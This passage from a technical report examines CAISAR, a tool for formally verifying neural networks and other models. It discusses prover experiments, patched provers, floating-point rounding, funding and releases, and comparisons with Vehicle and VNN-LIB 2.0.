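Another experiment tested whether a prover made for neural networks could replace SAVer. Alberti and colleagues took a support vector machine trained on MNIST digits, translated it into a graph and used PyRAT to check whether the model was locally robust around ten images. PyRAT and SAVer agreed on all ten images, finding that the property held for eight and failed for two. SAVer took about 45 milliseconds per image on average, while PyRAT took about 20 seconds, some 450 times as long.

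PyRAT's times were all between 18.5 and 22 seconds, whether or not the property held. This suggests that much of the time was fixed overhead, such as loading and translating the model, which the developers might be able to reduce. The test was also easy because the support vector machine had a linear kernel, so each comparison between two classes is a linear function whose worst case is simple to calculate. The paper does not give the number of support vectors. Still, 20 seconds is acceptable for a one-time check, and SAVer no longer seems to be under active development.

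The paper's two examples with pairs of networks went worse. In the first, one network processes a slightly altered input and passes its output to a second network, which should still give the correct label. Each input value could change by up to 0.01, and the provers had an hour. nnenum and PyRAT timed out. maraboupy returned "invalid", which the authors think most likely means it found a counterexample. Given maraboupy's record on the edited ACAS Xu networks, this result is weak evidence unless someone confirms the counterexample by running the two networks on it.

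The second example checks whether the first outputs of two networks always stay within 0.125 of each other when both networks take the same five inputs, each between 0 and 1. Every prover timed out. The paper does not give the size of the networks in either example, so it is unclear whether the provers failed on large or small networks. The examples show that CAISAR can translate such properties, but neither includes a proof.

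Provers have since begun to accept properties of this kind directly. PyRAT's 2026 competition entry supports multiple networks and inputs through VNN-LIB 2.0. That year's competition included two new ACAS Xu sets, "isomorphic" and "monotonic", with 50 problems each, which exist only in the new format. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 100 problems and PyRAT solved 90. Ladner and colleagues do not describe the problems, but the names suggest that they compare different networks or runs of one network.

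### Two patched provers

Alberti and colleagues write that CAISAR can send complex properties to existing provers "without modifying them", but the archive for the earlier version of their paper contains patches for two provers, Marabou and nnenum. The Marabou patch removes a requirement that inputs have identical shapes, and the nnenum patch removes a restriction that prevented a network's input from appearing more than once in the graph. In the accompanying text, the team acknowledges that this "somewhat contradicts" the claim, but argues that the patches affect only the parts that read the network, not the method of proof. The team also says it was preparing to submit the changes to both projects.

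That defence is reasonable in theory. But graph editing regularly produces networks that use an input more than once, and an unpatched copy of nnenum could reject some of them. The Marabou patch removes a check on shapes, which could in principle turn an error message into a wrong answer. The archive's expected results already include maraboupy's false counterexamples to properties 4, 5 and 9. The archive does not include a test of whether the patch has this effect, and the patch would not obviously explain the failure on the rescaled property 10, where the network needed no editing.

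### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Even a correct proof may not fully apply to the program that runs, because the proof may assume exact arithmetic while the program rounds its results. In single precision, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. Adding the same numbers in a different order, 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000), gives 1. A network performs thousands or millions of additions, and their order can depend on the processor and the software library.

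*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU. SoftSign(x) = x / (1 + |x|) never decreases as x grows, and a proof over the real numbers would confirm this. In single precision, however, SoftSign(15) is 0.9375, but SoftSign of the slightly larger input 15.00000286 is about 0.93749994, so the property does not hold for the program. The difference is tiny, but the paper cites earlier work in which such discrepancies were large enough to invalidate many proofs about neural networks.

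Rounding errors can arise both in the prover's own calculations and in those of the deployed network. PyRAT has a mode that accounts for the prover's errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so the true real-number result always stays inside the computed range. Lemesle and colleagues note that this mode works only on CPUs, not GPUs, and that users can switch it off for speed. Even with the mode on, the guarantee they describe applies to the network as a mathematical function and does not cover rounding in the software that later runs the network.

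The same problem affects counterexamples. The VNN-COMP 2026 organisers ran every reported counterexample in one fixed version of a standard program, ONNX Runtime. If the output met the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the prover still got its points, but the result could not overturn another prover's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that results very close to the limit may still depend on how the network runs.

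One alternative is to verify the network's actual code, including its rounding. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verification tools on 912 small C programs, from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 learned numbers. On average, the tools gave correct answers for 11% of the programs and wrong answers for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. For now, a more practical precaution is to prove a slightly stricter property than necessary. If a score must stay below 1500, a proof that it stays below 1499 is enough as long as the rounding error is less than 1. Someone has to check that separately, because a "valid" answer from CAISAR does not cover it.

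## Who uses CAISAR, and how does it compare with similar tools?

The published experiments on CAISAR use standard research examples, mainly ACAS Xu and MNIST, but CEA-List also reports industrial use. CEA-List developed CAISAR as part of Confiance.ai, a French programme on trustworthy AI. Its undated web page, *AI robustness and safety characterization software*, lists one industrial application, weld inspection at the carmaker Renault, and two academic users, Dortmund Technical University and the Lab for AI Verification in Edinburgh. The page also mentions two research programmes with partner companies. Alberti and colleagues count DeepGreen, a CEA-led programme on neural networks embedded in devices, among CAISAR's industrial uses.

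Outsiders cannot check any of this because the industrial cases are not public. For the Renault case, CEA-List does not say which property it wanted to prove, how large the model was or whether a prover gave an answer. It also does not claim that any company relies on CAISAR to approve a product. No other package in the OCaml package index depends on CAISAR, but this is weak evidence about how widely it is used, since most users would run CAISAR as a program rather than build it into their own software.

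CAISAR's use in teaching is better documented. In summer 2025, the team taught a week-long course on formal verification at the European Summer School on Artificial Intelligence and put the material online. CAISAR's news page also reports that the 2025 paper received its conference's "Reusable" badge, which conferences usually give when reviewers find that others can rerun and adapt the experiments.

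### Funding and releases

Research tools in this field are often abandoned early, as SAVer seems to have been. CAISAR has a dedicated development team and what Alberti and colleagues call the "durable support" of CEA-List. Part of its funding comes from SAIF and DeepGreen, two projects under the French government's France 2030 investment plan. According to *caisarversion Documentation*, the software is licensed under LGPL 2.1, which lets anyone use and change it but requires those who distribute a changed version to share its source code.

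CAISAR's release notes show a steady pace, with a major release about every six months since the end of 2023:

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13 July 2022 | First public release |
| 0.2 | 19 June 2023 | nnenum, alpha-beta-CROWN and AIMOS; VNN-LIB output; first manual |
| 1.0 | 8 December 2023 | Vectors, datasets and models in WhyML |
| 2.0 | 19 June 2024 | Proofs about several networks at once |
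| 3.0 | 10 January 2025 | Installation with a single command |
| 4.0 | 20 June 2025 | Quantised networks; full translation of support vector machines; an interface for other programs |
| 5.0 | 19 December 2025 | Global robustness; adjustable prover precision |

By November 2026, the OCaml package index also listed CAISAR 6.0, but the index's automatic build service had not yet tested it. The developers do not seem to have published a list of changes for this version.

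### The case for a specification language

The 2022 paper names two earlier platforms that put several provers behind one interface, ProDeep and DNNV. ProDeep deals with robustness, while CAISAR was meant to cover a wider range of properties. DNNV has its own property language, DNNP, which Cordeiro and colleagues criticise for lacking strong typing. Strong typing lets a computer catch many mistakes in a specification before any prover runs. CAISAR's specification language, WhyML, is strongly typed, so CAISAR still has the advantage on this point.

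Cordeiro and colleagues argue more broadly that neural network verification needs better languages as much as faster provers. Cordeiro's co-authors include Julien Girard-Satabin and Augustin Lemesle, who work on CAISAR and PyRAT at CEA, and Matthew Daggitt and Ekaterina Komendantskaya, who develop Vehicle, the other main specification language in the field. These four therefore have a stake in the argument, although the paper also criticises both CAISAR and Vehicle.

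A network cannot learn robustness from its training examples alone, because robustness concerns all the points around each example, and most of these are not in the data. Developers therefore often search for neighbouring points on which the network performs badly and add them to the training set. But the property encouraged in training may differ from the one the prover later checks, and researchers have found such mismatches even for simple robustness. To avoid this, Cordeiro and colleagues propose writing the property once, in one language, and generating both the training objective and the prover's query from it.

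Vehicle can generate training objectives from a specification. CAISAR starts from a finished model, so its users have to make sure themselves that the training objective matches the property. For example, the first ACAS Xu property requires a score of at most 1500, so the training objective could include a penalty of max(0, score − 1500). The penalty would be 0 for a score of 1400 and 20 for a score of 1520, so training would push the network towards satisfying the property.

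The paper also explains why a specification language should be able to read datasets. Developers usually check robustness around each image in a dataset, which can contain millions of images, too many to write into a specification. Both CAISAR and Vehicle can load the images from a separate file.

### Vehicle and proofs about whole systems

A proof that a collision-avoidance network satisfies property 1 does not show that two aircraft will stay apart. That also depends on the surrounding software, the pilots and the physics of flight. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, use Vehicle to connect the two levels. Their method splits the proof into two parts:

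ψ(N) ∧ ∀f, ψ(f) ⇒ Φ(W(S(f)))

Here N is the network, S is the software around it, W is a model of the physical world, and Φ is the safety property of the whole system. ψ is a condition on the network alone. A neural network prover checks the first part, that N satisfies ψ. The second part is that the system is safe with any function f that satisfies ψ. A person proves this in an interactive theorem prover, a program that checks each step of the proof. The theorem prover never has to load the network, which is important because these programs handle networks of realistic size poorly.

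The paper's main example is a car that must stay on a straight road in a crosswind. At each time step, a sensor measures how far the car is from the centre, with an error of at most 0.25, and the wind can change by at most 1. The network receives the current reading s₁ and the previous reading s₀, and returns a change in the car's sideways velocity. The condition ψ is that, whenever both readings are between −3.25 and 3.25,

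−1.25 < f(s₁, s₀) + 2s₁ − s₀ < 1.25

In other words, the network's answer must be within 1.25 of s₀ − 2s₁. With a perfect sensor and a steady wind, a change of exactly s₀ − 2s₁ would bring the car back to the centre one step later. Three things can push it off:

- the network's deviation from that value, by less than 1.25;
- sensor errors, by at most 0.75, because the current reading counts twice and the previous one once;
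- a change in the wind, by at most 1.

The car therefore ends up less than 3 units from the centre. The next reading must be below 3.25 in size, so ψ applies again, and the same reasoning holds at every later step. If the car starts safely on a road that extends 3 units to either side, it never leaves the road.

CAISAR could handle the first part. The condition ψ involves one network and simple arithmetic, so a user could write it in WhyML and send it to several provers. The second part needs induction over an unlimited number of time steps, and none of the nine outside tools CAISAR calls is an interactive theorem prover. Why3 can send goals to interactive provers, so connecting CAISAR to one may be feasible, but CAISAR's release notes up to version 5.0 do not describe such a connection.

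Vehicle exports ψ to the theorem provers Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. Daggitt and colleagues proved the car safe in all four. They also used Rocq for a harder example, a medical device whose network controls the concentration of a drug in a patient's body. Time is continuous in this example, so the proof involves differential equations. One condition on the network is that its output must fall below 0.001 when the concentration is within 1% of the safe limit.

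The theorem prover accepts ψ without proving it again, so an error in Vehicle or in the neural network prover could invalidate the combined proof. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that users must trust Vehicle's compiler, but consider the risk low because the language is small. For Agda and Rocq, Vehicle also stores a fingerprint of the verified network file to detect if someone later replaces the network. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions lack this safeguard.

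### What CAISAR offers instead

CAISAR's main advantage over Vehicle is that it supports more provers. Cordeiro and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Vehicle "connects to far fewer tools", and the 2026 paper still describes verification through Marabou alone. Alberti and colleagues discovered maraboupy's false counterexamples by comparing several provers, which a Vehicle user with only Marabou would have to set up by hand. Since version 0.2, adding a prover that reads VNN-LIB to CAISAR has required changing only "two small files", according to the release announcement.

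CAISAR also covers more kinds of model than Vehicle. Vehicle's specifications are about neural networks, whereas CAISAR accepts support vector machines and gradient-boosted trees made with the XGBoost library. A gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and is commonly used for tabular data, such as credit records. However, CAISAR handles gradient-boosted models through a separate pipeline, so they do not benefit from the graph translation that lets neural network provers verify support vector machines.

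Vehicle's specification language is more expressive than WhyML, which CAISAR uses. Its types can include the size of a vector, so an ACAS Xu input would have the type `Tensor Real [5]`, and the type checker would reject a vector of four numbers before any prover started. WhyML's types cannot include sizes, so CAISAR users have to add conditions such as `has_length x 5`. Cordeiro and colleagues also consider WhyML less suited to building large specifications from small reusable parts.

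CAISAR seems the better choice for an engineer who wants to check a finished model and compare several answers. Vehicle makes more sense when the goal is a proof about a whole system and someone on the team can use an interactive theorem prover.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

Much of CAISAR's translation exists because version 1 of VNN-LIB could describe only one run of one network. Daggitt (2025) announced version 2.0, which removes that restriction, on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*. A query can now involve several networks, each with several inputs and outputs, and can refer to values in a network's hidden layers.

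This could make some graph editing unnecessary. For example, a version 2.0 query comparing a network with its compressed copy could refer to the two original files instead of a merged one. The prover would then check the networks in actual use, which would address the objection to merged files. Verification might also be faster, since provers would no longer have to process the nodes that CAISAR adds.

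The new standard also has a formal semantics, a mathematical definition of what each query means. It covers the rounded arithmetic of various number formats and an approximate form of real arithmetic. This removes one obstacle to proving that CAISAR's translation preserves the meaning of a property. The vagueness of ONNX is still an obstacle, although Cordeiro and colleagues report that an ONNX working group has started on a stricter profile for safety-related systems.

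Provers do not have to support the whole standard, which defines subsets of the language and a common command that provers can use to report their capabilities. CAISAR could use these reports to rule out unsuitable provers automatically, which would be a modest step towards choosing one for the user.

Alpha-beta-CROWN and PyRAT could already handle the new format at VNN-COMP 2026. To speed up adoption, Daggitt offered libraries for reading the format and planned to have a team of students help upgrade existing provers in 2026. According to the 2026 Vehicle paper, provers for non-linear properties were still incompatible. This matters more for Vehicle than for CAISAR, because Vehicle requires new provers to support version 2.0, while CAISAR can translate into several formats.

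CAISAR does not appear to write VNN-LIB 2.0 yet. The release notes for CAISAR 5.0, which came out five days after the standard, do not mention it. CAISAR's own language would remain useful even if CAISAR supported the new format, since the announced features of VNN-LIB 2.0 do not include reading datasets. Someone checking robustness around a hundred images would still need a tool to turn the images into queries.
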